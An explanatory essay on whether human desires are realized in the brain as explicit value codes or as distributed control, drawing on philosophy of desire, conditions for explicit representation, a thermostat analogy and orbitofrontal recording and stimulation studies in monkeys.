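# How human desires are realized in the brain: explicit value codes or distributed control

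## What a desire is and which parts of the brain are in question

A desire is a state of wanting something, and it normally inclines a person to act to get it. Thirst is a desire, and so is the wish to live by the sea or to see a child do well. Hunger, drugs and brain injury can all change what a person wants, so researchers assume that desires depend on the brain, but they disagree about the form desires take there. According to one family of theories, the brain contains explicit codes for values and goals. These are, roughly, neural activity that stands for the worth of an option, or for an outcome to bring about, in a form that the rest of the brain can use directly. According to the rival family, wanting is spread over habits, bodily drives, competing plans for action and large populations of neurons, and is not held in any single place. The dispute also matters to debates about artificial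 intelligence, because some writers say a machine has goals only if it represents them explicitly, and people may not meet that condition.

Suppose a woman at her desk wants a coffee. She thinks of the café downstairs, feels a little annoyed that she has no coffee, and gets up. Several things in her brain might be the desire. Some neurons may fire faster the more she would enjoy the drink, and a pattern of activity may keep the café in mind while she looks for her purse. There may also be an association, learned over years, between ten o'clock and walking downstairs, and a partly prepared hand movement. All of these could be present at once, and it is far from clear that any one of them is the desire.

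Her wish for a coffee now is what philosophers call an occurrent desire, one that is currently affecting her thoughts, feelings or movements. Her taste for coffee in general is a standing desire, which lasts for years, even through sleep, when it may have no effect at all. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, give the example of Romeo, who all his life, even while asleep, wants Juliet to fare well. Neural activity comes and goes within seconds, so if Romeo's standing desire is anything in his brain, it is more likely to be a lasting feature, such as the strength of the connections between neurons. Some philosophers conclude that only occurrent desires are real and that standing desires are just tendencies to form them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a reason to doubt this. When Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's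 kitchen, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to know what teas were available.

Philosophers also distinguish intrinsic desires, for things a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things she wants as a means to something else. A person can want coffee in either way, or both. If the woman wants it only to stay awake, her desire depends on a belief about caffeine and should vanish when she learns that the café has only decaf. If she wants the taste, the news should matter much less. Two people who buy the same coffee may therefore want different things, and an experimenter who only counts the cups they buy will miss this difference.

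### What philosophers take a desire to be

The most widely held account identifies a desire with a disposition to act. In the version its defenders now prefer, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Without the clause about belief, a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Even with it, the account faces a counterexample from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves in just that way, though he doesn't want to. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing its object, and the player's belief has no such function. Lauria and Deonna complain that most writers assume the dispositional view and few defend it in detail. The view puts few constraints on how the brain realizes a desire,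 because anything that grounds the disposition will do, however scattered it is.

Functionalists make the stronger claim that a desire is an inner state with a particular causal role. In *Desire*, Pettit (1998) describes the central part of that role as collaborating with belief to generate action. A fuller account would include making the thought of coffee pleasant and drawing attention to cafés. Many functionalists add that the state represents its object, so that something inside the woman stands for her drinking a coffee. On this version, neuroscientists can look for a state with the right causes, effects and content, though it could turn out that no such state exists.

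Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson deny that a desire is an inner state of this kind. They hold that a whole organism has a desire when its behaviour fits a pattern that an observer can make sense of by ascribing that desire to it. The woman wants a coffee because that interpretation fits what she does and says better than any other. Her brain produces the behaviour, but no part of it needs to correspond to the desire. Taken strictly, the view implies that almost no discovery in neuroscience could show that people lack desires, which some readers will count as a strength and others as a reason for suspicion.

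A smaller group identifies desire with the workings of the reward system, the circuits that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Timothy Schroeder has the best-developed version, in which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Carolyn Morillo had earlier identified desire with pleasure, and pleasure with activity in the same circuits. Schroeder's theory awkwardly implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way.

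These accounts leave out a very old idea, that to desire something is to see it as good. Warren Quinn imagined a man who switches on every radio he meets but sees nothing good in doing so, and concluded that the man does not really want the radios on. Against the idea, a severely depressed person may judge that a friend's happiness would be good and yet not desire it. The idea matters here because so much neuroscience concerns subjective value, and a brain signal for subjective value might look like a neural version of seeing something as good. Neuroscientists use the term to mean how much an option is worth to the chooser, as inferred from choices. A person can choose an option that does not seem good to her, so finding such a signal would not by itself settle whether desiring something means seeing it as good.

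### The regions

The brain's signalling cells, neurons, communicate mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Experimenters usually summarise a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. A neuron tracks a variable, such as the size of a reward, when its rate rises or falls with that variable. The rate omits the precise timing of spikes, which can also carry information. *Hierarchical Distribution of Reward Representation in the Cortical and Hippocampal Regions*, a study of male rats performing a choice task, found that one part of the hippocampus carried information about reward in this timing.

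Research on wanting focuses mainly on a few brain regions. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, and many researchers think it helps to establish how much an expected outcome is worth at the moment. It belongs to the prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front of the frontal lobe, which seems to maintain goals and rules despite distractions. The striatum lies deeper in the brain and is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a set of nuclei that help to select and learn actions. It receives signals from most of the cortex and appears to strengthen actions that have led to reward. Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send fibres to the striatum, the PFC and elsewhere. Their best-known signal is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates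 hunger, thirst and body temperature. The premotor cortex, just in front of the strip of cortex that sends out movement commands, prepares actions.

One-line job descriptions like these are useful but rather crude. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings by 12 laboratories from 139 mice. Each mouse turned a small wheel to move a striped patch to the centre of a screen and got water when it succeeded. The probes reached 279 brain areas and picked up 621,733 units, of which 75,708 met strict criteria for single neurons. Signals about the patch were fairly confined, but signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were also widespread. A researcher who records in only one region and finds neurons that respond to reward has therefore learned less about that region than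 it might seem.

### What the methods can show

Fine electrodes placed in or beside neurons record single spikes to the millisecond, but only at the electrodes' locations. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain of a healthy volunteer without surgery. It measures blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a lag of seconds. Each small cube of tissue in the image holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Both methods yield correlations. *Causal mapping of human brain function* (Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues, 2022) points out that the earliest maps of the human brain came from studying the effects of damage and stimulation, that imaging largely replaced these methods, and that imaging alone cannot establish causes.

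A correlation between neural activity and a feature of the world can mislead in two ways. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Suppose that some neurons fire faster for ripe apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red, the neurons may be responding to colour instead, and ruling this out requires testing ripe green apples. Even if the neurons do carry information about ripeness, the rest of the brain may not use it, for instance because the activity has spilled over from a neighbouring area.

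Pohl and colleagues measure how much knowing a neural response r reduces uncertainty about a feature s, here ripeness. This reduction is the mutual information I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r), where H(s) is the uncertainty about ripeness before the response is known and H(s|r) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I(s;r) by H(s) gives a score from 0 to 1, which they call sensitivity. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(s;r) equals I(r;s), and even a perfect score does not show what causes what. To show that the brain uses the information, an experimenter has to change r and see whether behaviour or later processing changes with it.

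*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) found that a brain area's activity can predict a decision even when the area appears unnecessary for making it. Katz and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and to answer with an eye movement. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal lobe, activity built up during the judgement, as theorists expected of a decision in progress. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation, the activity of LIP neurons predicted the monkey's choice at 0.70 on average, against 0.54 for neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion. Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with a drug. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by only 3.7%, a change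 that could easily be due to chance.

That null result does not prove that the area has no causal role, because other tissue can compensate for a silenced area. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, in four monkeys, and followed their choices trial by trial. At first the animals chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500, although the neurons were still silent, so other tissue had presumably taken over. Compensation may not fully explain the earlier result, since Katz and colleagues looked for signs of it and saw none, but it is reason enough to distrust any conclusion that rests on an average over a long session.

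Permanent damage, or lesions, poses similar problems. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, value lesions because they can show which regions a function needs, whereas imaging shows only which regions take part. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, explains that researchers strengthen this inference by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A but spares B, and damage to another area does the reverse. But strokes and tumours cross anatomical borders. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* also describes how damage in one place disturbs intact regions connected to it, so a lost function need not have been located in the damaged area. Even classic cases have needed revision. High-resolution scans of the lesions in Paul Broca's patients,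 on which he had based his claim about speech, showed damage that was larger and closer to the midline than he had described.

Stimulation, by contrast, adds activity. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed current into groups of MT neurons that favoured one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. This is strong evidence that the brain uses those neurons' signals. But current also travels along fibres to connected areas, so the effect may arise somewhere other than at the electrode.

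### Why so many monkeys and rodents

Most of these interventions require opening the skull, which no ethics committee would allow in healthy volunteers for research. Surgeons do sometimes stimulate or record from patients' brains, but they choose the sites for medical reasons. Magnetic stimulation from outside the head is safe in people, but the standard equipment reaches only the outer part of the brain, not the striatum or the hypothalamus. Most of the intervention studies that Pohl and colleagues cite used monkeys, and only the one with magnetic stimulation used people. Rodents are also useful because a few probes can sample much of a mouse's brain, and geneticists can make chosen types of neuron respond to light or to a drug.

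Animal experiments cover only a narrow range of desires. A laboratory monkey works for drops of juice, often over many thousands of trials, and Katz and colleagues suggest that such extensive training may create some of the decision signals that experimenters record. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on a desire such as the wish to live by the sea. The frontal lobe is also much larger in people than in rats, and anatomists still argue over which of its parts correspond. Animals can't say what they want, so experimenters must infer their desires from behaviour, and the inference depends on a view about what desires are. On Schroeder's theory, a rat that learns from sugar because it represents sugar as a reward has a desire for sugar in the full sense. If desiring something means seeing it as good, or as something there is reason to do, the same rat may have only a drive, and the recordings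 from its brain would be evidence about drives.

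## What it takes to represent something explicitly

Many functionalists hold that a desire must also represent its object. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who thought the mind worked much like a computer, made this requirement stricter. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he held that to have a belief or desire is to stand in some relation to a mental representation with the same content, and that this representation produces the belief's or desire's effects. Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000) quotes his slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", where "intentional" means being about something. On this view, if a woman goes downstairs because she wants a coffee, something in her brain has to represent her having a coffee, and it has to help move her legs.

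Daniel Dennett had already doubted this because of a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from computations about other matters.

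*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes several ways this could happen. The program might evaluate moves by the least valuable pieces first and consider the queen only if none of those moves scores well. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make with minor pieces early on, the queen will come out too soon. Or the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. In that case the supposed goal is partly a product of how other people play. The program could even contain the instruction to bring the queen out early and still not represent it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. He thinks a system has a belief only if the representation is available as a premise in its reasoning and can be corrected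 by evidence.

Fodor replied by narrowing the demand to what he called core cases, the beliefs and desires that occur as episodes in a mental process and cause what comes next. When the program moves its queen, it has to represent the positions of the pieces and the moves under consideration, because the computation operates on them. It needn't represent the rules by which it operates, or a generalization that an observer draws from its games. Fodor treated other cases as derivative and accepted that people can have beliefs and desires that are only dispositions to form explicit ones. On this view, the woman's craving at ten o'clock needs an explicit representation, but she can have a lasting taste for coffee without one.

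The reply protects the slogan but leaves a gap. Egan (1995) complains in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that nobody on Fodor's side has explained how a standing belief comes to play a part in a particular piece of thinking, and the same is true of standing desires. Chandler also thinks that attributions without an inner representation can explain behaviour. Some fungi catch roundworms by tightening a small loop around them, and Chandler says that such a fungus tacitly desires to kill the worm, because that is what the loop is for. Fodor doubted that an attribution could explain anything unless an inner cause lay behind it. Much of the disagreement, then, is over how many human desires are episodes of the kind he had in mind. If much of what people do resembles the chess program's handling of its queen, Fodor's demand could be correct but apply to only a small share of human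 desires.

### When information counts as explicit

The demand also depends on what "explicit" means. Under Dennett's 1982 definition, which Chandler quotes, information is explicit in a system if a physical structure that has an interpretation exists in the right place, along with some mechanism for reading it. Words on a page, with a reader, are the obvious model. Definitions of this kind are based on the structure and leave out the work of reading it, so a message in a very difficult cipher would count as explicit as long as somebody could eventually decode it.

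In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), David Kirsh argued that the common intuitions about explicitness conflict with one another, and he proposed to judge explicitness by the processing a system needs to use the information. On his account, information is explicit only if the system can use it in constant time, meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the problem. Suppose a computer holds a long unsorted list of house prices. Fetching the price at a known position takes the same few steps whether the list has ten entries or a million, so each price is explicit. Finding the highest price means going through the whole list, which takes longer as the list grows, so the list does not explicitly represent which price is highest, even though it contains the information needed to work that out.

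Kirsh's limit might rule out the representations proposed by Fodor, who believed that people think in inner sentences with a grammar. The closest analogue is probably a sentence in formal logic, and working out its meaning takes more than the constant time Kirsh allows. Chandler thinks this is not a serious problem, because the information becomes explicit once the system has extracted and used it. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes a middle position, keeping a requirement on structure but treating explicitness as a matter of degree. That seems sensible for brains, because the number of steps needed to extract information varies, with no natural cutoff.

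Neuroscientists have a working test that resembles Kirsh's but is stricter. They record the firing rates r₁, r₂, … rₙ of many neurons and look for fixed weights w₁, w₂, … wₙ and a constant b such that the sum

ŝ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + b

gives a good estimate ŝ of the feature s that interests them. This is a linear readout, and if it works they call the information explicit. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) gives the reason: a single neuron that received signals from enough of these cells could compute roughly such a sum by itself. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) likewise treats information as explicit when the next neurons along could plausibly extract it in a single step.

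Information can be present in neurons and still fail the test. Suppose two neurons each either fire or stay silent, and a person wants coffee when exactly one of them fires. A downstream neuron adds up their signals with weights w₁ and w₂ and responds when the sum exceeds a threshold θ. It should stay silent when neither neuron fires, so θ must be at least zero. It should respond to either neuron alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the downstream neuron responds when both fire, even though the person doesn't want coffee. No choice of weights avoids this, though a second layer of neurons would. The retina is a real example. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that its signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, but that the brain has to process them much further before a linear readout can recover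 it.

Pohl and colleagues doubt that anyone should set this test in advance. Linear codes are convenient, but the brain is a deep network that can approximate codes of any complexity, and even single neurons compute nonlinear functions of their inputs. They want to determine by experiment which codes the brain reads. A successful linear readout is therefore good evidence that information is easy to use, but a failed one shows much less, because the brain may rely on a more complicated code.

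Information can also be easy for a system to use without being used. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) reports that people can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how a viewer will categorize the object. Baker and colleagues separate four properties that the word "representation" often covers: a state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, its format may be usable, and the system may use it. They don't choose one definition because researchers with different purposes need different ones.

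### The argument from distributed networks

The tests so far concern one piece of information at a time. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew attention to how a mind keeps its many beliefs and desires apart. Ordinary thinking about people, which philosophers call folk psychology, treats a belief or desire as a state that has a content, causes behaviour, and is functionally discrete, meaning that it can come or go more or less alone and can be active on one occasion and idle on another. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could take her to the office. On this view, there is a fact about which desire did so this morning.

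Ramsey and colleagues then built a small artificial network in which facts like these seem to be missing. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences, using a learning procedure that adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". They trained a second network on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The second network stores one extra fact, but no particular part of it holds that fact, and the connection strengths of the two networks differ throughout. Every answer draws on many connections at once. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored fact, and not another, played a part in a given answer.

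They conclude that if human memory works like this at the psychological level, then beliefs do not exist, much as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, turned out not to exist. They say the argument extends to desires, but they take no position on whether human memory does work this way.

One reply is that the network may store its facts separately in a hidden way. A word processor scatters a sentence over many memory addresses, so a person inspecting the memory would struggle to find it, yet a user can delete it without changing other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues admit that such a scheme would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics have to show that it is likely. Other critics identify a belief with the pattern of activity that a sentence produces. In the first network, the pattern for "Dogs have fur" was 21, 75, 73 and 12 across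 the four hidden units. But a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, and a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Romeo's standing desire raises the same difficulty, but occurrent desires do not.

Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of "Dogs have fur" cannot be a cause from the fact that no separate part of the network represents it. Egan objects that this follows only if a cause has to be a separate part, which they do not argue for. She compares the representation to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one discrete thing that causes the disease, although the chemical structure that realizes it may have no special place in the laws of biochemistry. She also cites a very simple distributed network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation.

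That network matters more than the analogy, because it shows that a system can spread information over many connections and still keep its contents apart. The original comparison is also weaker than it looks, since two networks trained separately may differ throughout for reasons unrelated to the extra sentence. A better test would be to teach the first network "Fish have eggs" and see what else changes. Still, the argument identifies something that a linear readout does not measure, which is whether one desire can be changed independently of others. An experimenter could read a desire accurately from someone's brain activity and still be unable to alter it without disturbing many others.

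### Five conditions

These disputes yield five conditions on explicit representation. Below, r is an inner state and s is what it supposedly represents. For a desire, s is the outcome the person wants, or how much she wants it, so s need not already exist.

1. The state carries the information. Knowing r reduces uncertainty about s, so that I(s;r) is greater than zero, and it still does so when an experimenter holds constant the other things that usually accompany s.
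2. A simple readout recovers the information. One fixed weighted sum of the parts of r, or another operation that a single neuron could perform, gives s about as accurately as more elaborate methods do.
3. The system uses the state. If an experimenter changes r from the value that goes with s to the value that goes with some alternative s′, and changes nothing else, later processing and behaviour shift towards what would suit s′.
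4. The state keeps its code across situations. A readout fitted in one set of situations also recovers s in new ones, with the same weights.
5. An experimenter can change the state separately. Some change to r alters s and leaves the system's other contents as they were, apart from those that depend on s.

The conditions on information and use come from Fodor's concern with causes and from distinctions drawn by Baker and colleagues. Their category of usefulness is unnecessary here because information about what a person wants is bound to matter to her goals. The readout condition adapts Kirsh's limit to neurons. The code must be constant because, as Dennett points out, something has to read the representation, and a fixed mechanism cannot read a code that changes from one situation to the next. The separate-change condition is the discreteness that Ramsey and colleagues found in folk psychology.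 Its last clause is necessary because, as Egan remarks, someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something.

Few writers would insist on all five conditions, and each is a matter of degree. Pohl and colleagues would presumably object to the readout condition, so a state that fails only that one is a borderline case. The conditions also test for representation, not desire, so on the dispositional account from the previous section, a creature could meet none of them and still want things.

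### Two ways to keep a room at 20 degrees

A digital thermostat stores its target temperature, say 20 degrees, in a small piece of memory called a register. A circuit compares this number with a sensor's reading of the room temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. In binary the register contains 10100, and the circuit can recover the number by multiplying the digits by the fixed weights 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results, which is a linear readout. If someone changes the register to 23, the room warms to 23. The code means the same in any season or building, and changing it does not directly change the sensor's reading or the strength of the heater. Although hardly anyone thinks the thermostat wants the room to be warm, it meets all five conditions.

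A heater with no register and no sensor can still regulate temperature if it is made of a material that gives off less heat as it gets warmer. Suppose it produces 3,000 − 100T watts at a room temperature of T degrees Celsius, and the house loses 50 watts for every degree by which the room is warmer than the air outside. When it is 0 degrees outside, the temperature settles where the gain equals the loss, 3,000 − 100T = 50T, so T is 20. If the air outside warms to 6 degrees, the room settles at 22, whereas with an ordinary heater that always gives 1,000 watts it would have gone from 20 to 26. The special heater keeps the room closer to 20 degrees, although the number 20 is not stored anywhere in it.

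A defender of hidden representations might fit a dial that raises the 3,000 to 3,450, but the dial would meet only some of the conditions for a stored goal. In the same house on the same cold day, the room then settles at 23 degrees, so the dial's position carries information about the final temperature, a simple rule converts one into the other, and turning the dial has the right effect. But in a draughty house that loses 100 watts per degree, the original setting gives 15 degrees instead of 20, and the new one gives about 17 instead of 23, so the code does not carry over. The dial also fails the condition of separate change, because the only way to change the temperature the room settles at is to change how strongly the heater runs. The walls and the weather help determine that temperature, much as the opponents' play helps determine the chess program's supposed goal.

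When it is 0 degrees outside, both devices keep the first house at 20 degrees, so the indoor temperature doesn't show which one is installed. At 6 degrees outside, the thermostat still holds the room at 20, but the special heater lets it reach 22. Similarly, an animal's success in keeping itself fed and warm in its usual surroundings is little evidence that its brain contains an explicit goal.

### Explicit codes can be distributed

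An explicit representation can be spread over several parts of a device. Suppose the thermostat has two registers, which contain 13 and 7. The set point is their sum, 20, and the fan speed is their difference, 6. Neither register holds either number, and each helps to encode both. Yet a weighted sum of the registers recovers each number, with weights 1 and 1 for the set point and 1 and −1 for the fan speed. Adding 1.5 to each register, which gives 14.5 and 8.5, raises the set point to 23 and leaves the fan speed at 6. With a comparison circuit that uses the sum, this thermostat also meets all five conditions, although it stores its information in the overlapping way that Ramsey and colleagues thought incompatible with discrete states.

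A fuse is the reverse case. It protects a circuit by melting when the current rises above a limit, say 13 amps, and a single short piece of wire sets that limit. No other component can get the number 13 out of the wire, and an engineer can change the limit only by putting in a different wire. The limit is localized and implicit. Whether information is explicit is therefore independent of whether one part of the system or many parts carry it.

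| | One part carries it | Many parts carry it |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | A thermostat with its set point in one register | A thermostat whose two registers hold the set point as their sum |
| **Implicit** | A fuse wire with a fixed melting point | A heater, walls and weather that together keep a room near 20 degrees |

People who ask whether the brain has value codes or distributed control often blur these distinctions. Suppose that no single neuron tracks how much the woman wants her coffee, but a fixed weighted sum over a thousand neurons does, and that changing the sum changes what she buys. Her brain would then have a distributed value code. This is plausible because some neurons respond to several variables at once. If damage to one small nucleus stopped her drinking altogether, something there would be necessary for the desire, but the nucleus might represent nothing, like the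 fuse.

Distributed control is a separate issue because it concerns where the brain makes a choice, not how it stores information. Several circuits could each hold an explicit code for the value of coffee and compete to move a person's legs, with no single place where the decision happens. Both sides of the dispute would then be right. One region could also make every decision by comparing habits and partly prepared movements, without any code for value. Evidence that control is distributed therefore counts against explicit codes only if it also shows that the competing circuits lack them.

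## Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that track subjective value

The best evidence so far for an explicit value code comes from monkeys choosing between fruit juices. To look for such a code, experimenters must first use the animal's choices to measure how much each juice is worth to it. In the usual task, a monkey looks at a dot on a screen while two sets of coloured squares appear, perhaps one red square and three green ones. The colour indicates the juice and the number of squares indicates the amount. After a short delay, the monkey looks towards one set, and a spout delivers that juice. The amounts change from trial to trial over a session of 400 or 500 trials.

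Suppose the monkey prefers juice A. Offered one drop of each, it nearly always takes A, but as the amount of B goes up it takes B more and more often. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, describe the change with a curve. Without the extra terms for the order of the offers and for electrical stimulation, it is

P(monkey takes B) = Φ(X), where X = a₀ + a₁ log(qB/qA).

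Here qA and qB are the amounts on offer, log is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Other studies use a logistic curve, which has almost the same shape. With either curve, the monkey is indifferent when X is 0, which happens when qB/qA = exp(−a₀/a₁). This ratio is the relative value of the two juices.

If a₀ is −3.3 and a₁ is 3, the relative value is exp(1.1), or about 3, so one drop of A is worth three drops of B. When the monkey is offered two drops of B against one of A, X is about −1.2 and it takes B on 11% of trials. With four drops of B, it takes B on 80%. a₁ measures how consistent the monkey's choices are. If a₀ were −6.6 and a₁ were 6, the relative value would still be 3, but the monkey would take B on under 1% of trials with two drops of B and on 96% with four.

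The calculation assumes that a juice's value grows in proportion to its amount. Ballesta and colleagues accept that choices fitting the curve show only that the monkey behaves as if it weighed one juice against the other, not that its brain computes values. Economists have supposed since the 18th century that people compute and compare subjective values, but behaviour alone can't prove it.

### Three kinds of response

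Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded 931 cells in the OFC during this task and measured the firing of each in seven time windows. In 505 of them (54%), firing varied with the offers, and three variables explained most of the variation. Offer value cells track the value of one juice, whether or not the monkey chooses it. Chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses. Chosen juice cells fire at one rate when the monkey chooses A and another when it chooses B, regardless of the amounts.

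The table shows what the variables would be for a monkey that values one drop of A as much as three drops of B. Values are in drops of B.

| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 1 of B | A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 1 of B | A | 6 | 1 | 6 |

A chosen value cell should fire about equally in the last two rows because six drops of B and two drops of A are worth the same to this monkey, although they differ in taste and volume. In an animal that liked the two juices equally, the cell should fire much more when the animal chose six drops of B than when it chose two drops of A. This is why Padoa-Schioppa and Assad describe the code as one for subjective value and not for some physical property of the juice.

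In fewer than 5% of the cells, activity depended on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes. In many other brain areas, value alters activity tied to a particular movement or place on the screen. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded that the monkey first chooses between goods and then plans the movement.

Later recordings support part of this. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports on 786 OFC cells from two monkeys, whose firing typically did not depend on an offer's location. Some cells encoded the value of a particular juice, as before, but others encoded the value of whichever option required more, or less, effort. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found the same three groups of cells, but these represented the options by their position in space. In *Neurons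 in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other, and many OFC cells tracked the difference in value between them, which is not one of the three variables. Several laboratories agree that value signals exist in the OFC, but the list of variables may depend on the species and the task, and some researchers doubt that the cells fall into separate classes.

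### Menus and transitive choice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, tested whether neurons encode a juice's value in the same way regardless of the alternative. They recorded from the neurons while monkeys chose among three juices, offered two at a time. Cells that tracked the value of one juice typically responded to it in the same way whichever other juice was on offer, a property called menu invariance. A value code that changed with the available options would be a poor basis for choice.

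Keeping an option's value the same when the alternatives change helps ensure transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The Harvard Gazette (2007), in *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics*, gives the example of a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and so orders the lobster without reconsidering the salmon. Suppose her brain scored lobster at 5, steak at 4 and salmon at 3, but lobster's score fell to 2 whenever salmon was on the menu. She would choose lobster over steak, steak over salmon, and salmon over lobster. This can't happen if each dish keeps a single score and she always takes the higher one, because numbers have a fixed order. The exchange rates must also be consistent. If one drop of A is worth three of B and one drop of B is worth two of C, then one drop of A must be worth six of C.

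Choices based on menu-invariant values are transitive, apart from noise, but an animal could also choose transitively by following a fixed ranking, without any cells that track value. The neural finding therefore shows that the OFC has a signal that could produce consistent choices, but leaves open whether monkeys choose consistently because of it.

The invariance also has limits in time. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing rate of offer value cells is a linear function of value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range of values available. For example, a cell whose rate rises by 10 spikes per second as the offer grows from zero to four drops gains 2.5 spikes per second per drop. After offers have ranged up to eight drops for a while, the same cell gains only 1.25 spikes per second per drop. This range adaptation lets the cell spread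 its limited range of firing rates over the values on offer. The monkeys' preferences don't change when the range does, so some later stage must correct for the adaptation.

### Changing a monkey's choices with current

Correlations like these can't show that the monkey uses the signal. Stimulation worked in MT because neurons that prefer the same direction of motion lie close together. In the OFC, cells for juice A are mixed with cells for juice B, so an electrode excites both.

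Ballesta and colleagues got round this with range adaptation. Suppose a current adds a small amount δr to the firing rate of every offer value cell nearby. If the cells use a span of rates Δr to cover a range of values ΔV, the extra firing is equivalent to an extra value of

δV = (δr/Δr) × ΔV.

The same current should thus add more value to the juice whose value has the wider range. If one unit is the value of a drop of B, suppose that A has ranged over 12 units and B over 6, and that the current raises firing by 5% of the neurons' firing range. A then gains 0.6 units and B gains 0.3. One drop of A, which had been worth three drops of B, would now equal 3.3 drops, so the monkey should choose A more often. If the two ranges were reversed, the same current in the same spot should push the monkey towards B.

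They tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys. In about half the trials, they delivered 50 microamps during the one second that the offers were on the screen. The shift in relative value correlated with the difference between the ranges, at about 0.34 or higher across sessions. In 33 cases they ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the ranges, and the bias tended to move as the formula predicts. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, which fits an increase in value because they normally respond faster when the chosen option is worth more.

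A correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation between sessions unexplained. Some of this is expected, because the current won't have been equally effective each time. The sign of the effect is more informative than its size. It's hard to think of another reason why the same current through the same electrode should favour whichever juice has the wider range.

High currents instead biased the monkeys' choices. In another experiment the offers appeared one after the other, and Ballesta and colleagues applied 100 microamps or more during one of them. The monkeys tended to choose the juice that was not on the screen during the current. This bias appeared in 29 sessions with current during the first offer and in 25 with current during the second. It was weaker at 50 microamps and gone at 25. Choices became more variable only when the current came during the second offer, when the monkey could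 start to compare the two, though the paper's abstract gives the impression that high current simply made choices more variable.

The proposed explanation for that bias is that current excites the cells for both juices, but the cells for the juice on the screen are already firing fast and have less room to speed up, so the absent juice gains more. Alternatively, strong current may replace the cells' normal output with a signal unrelated to the offer.

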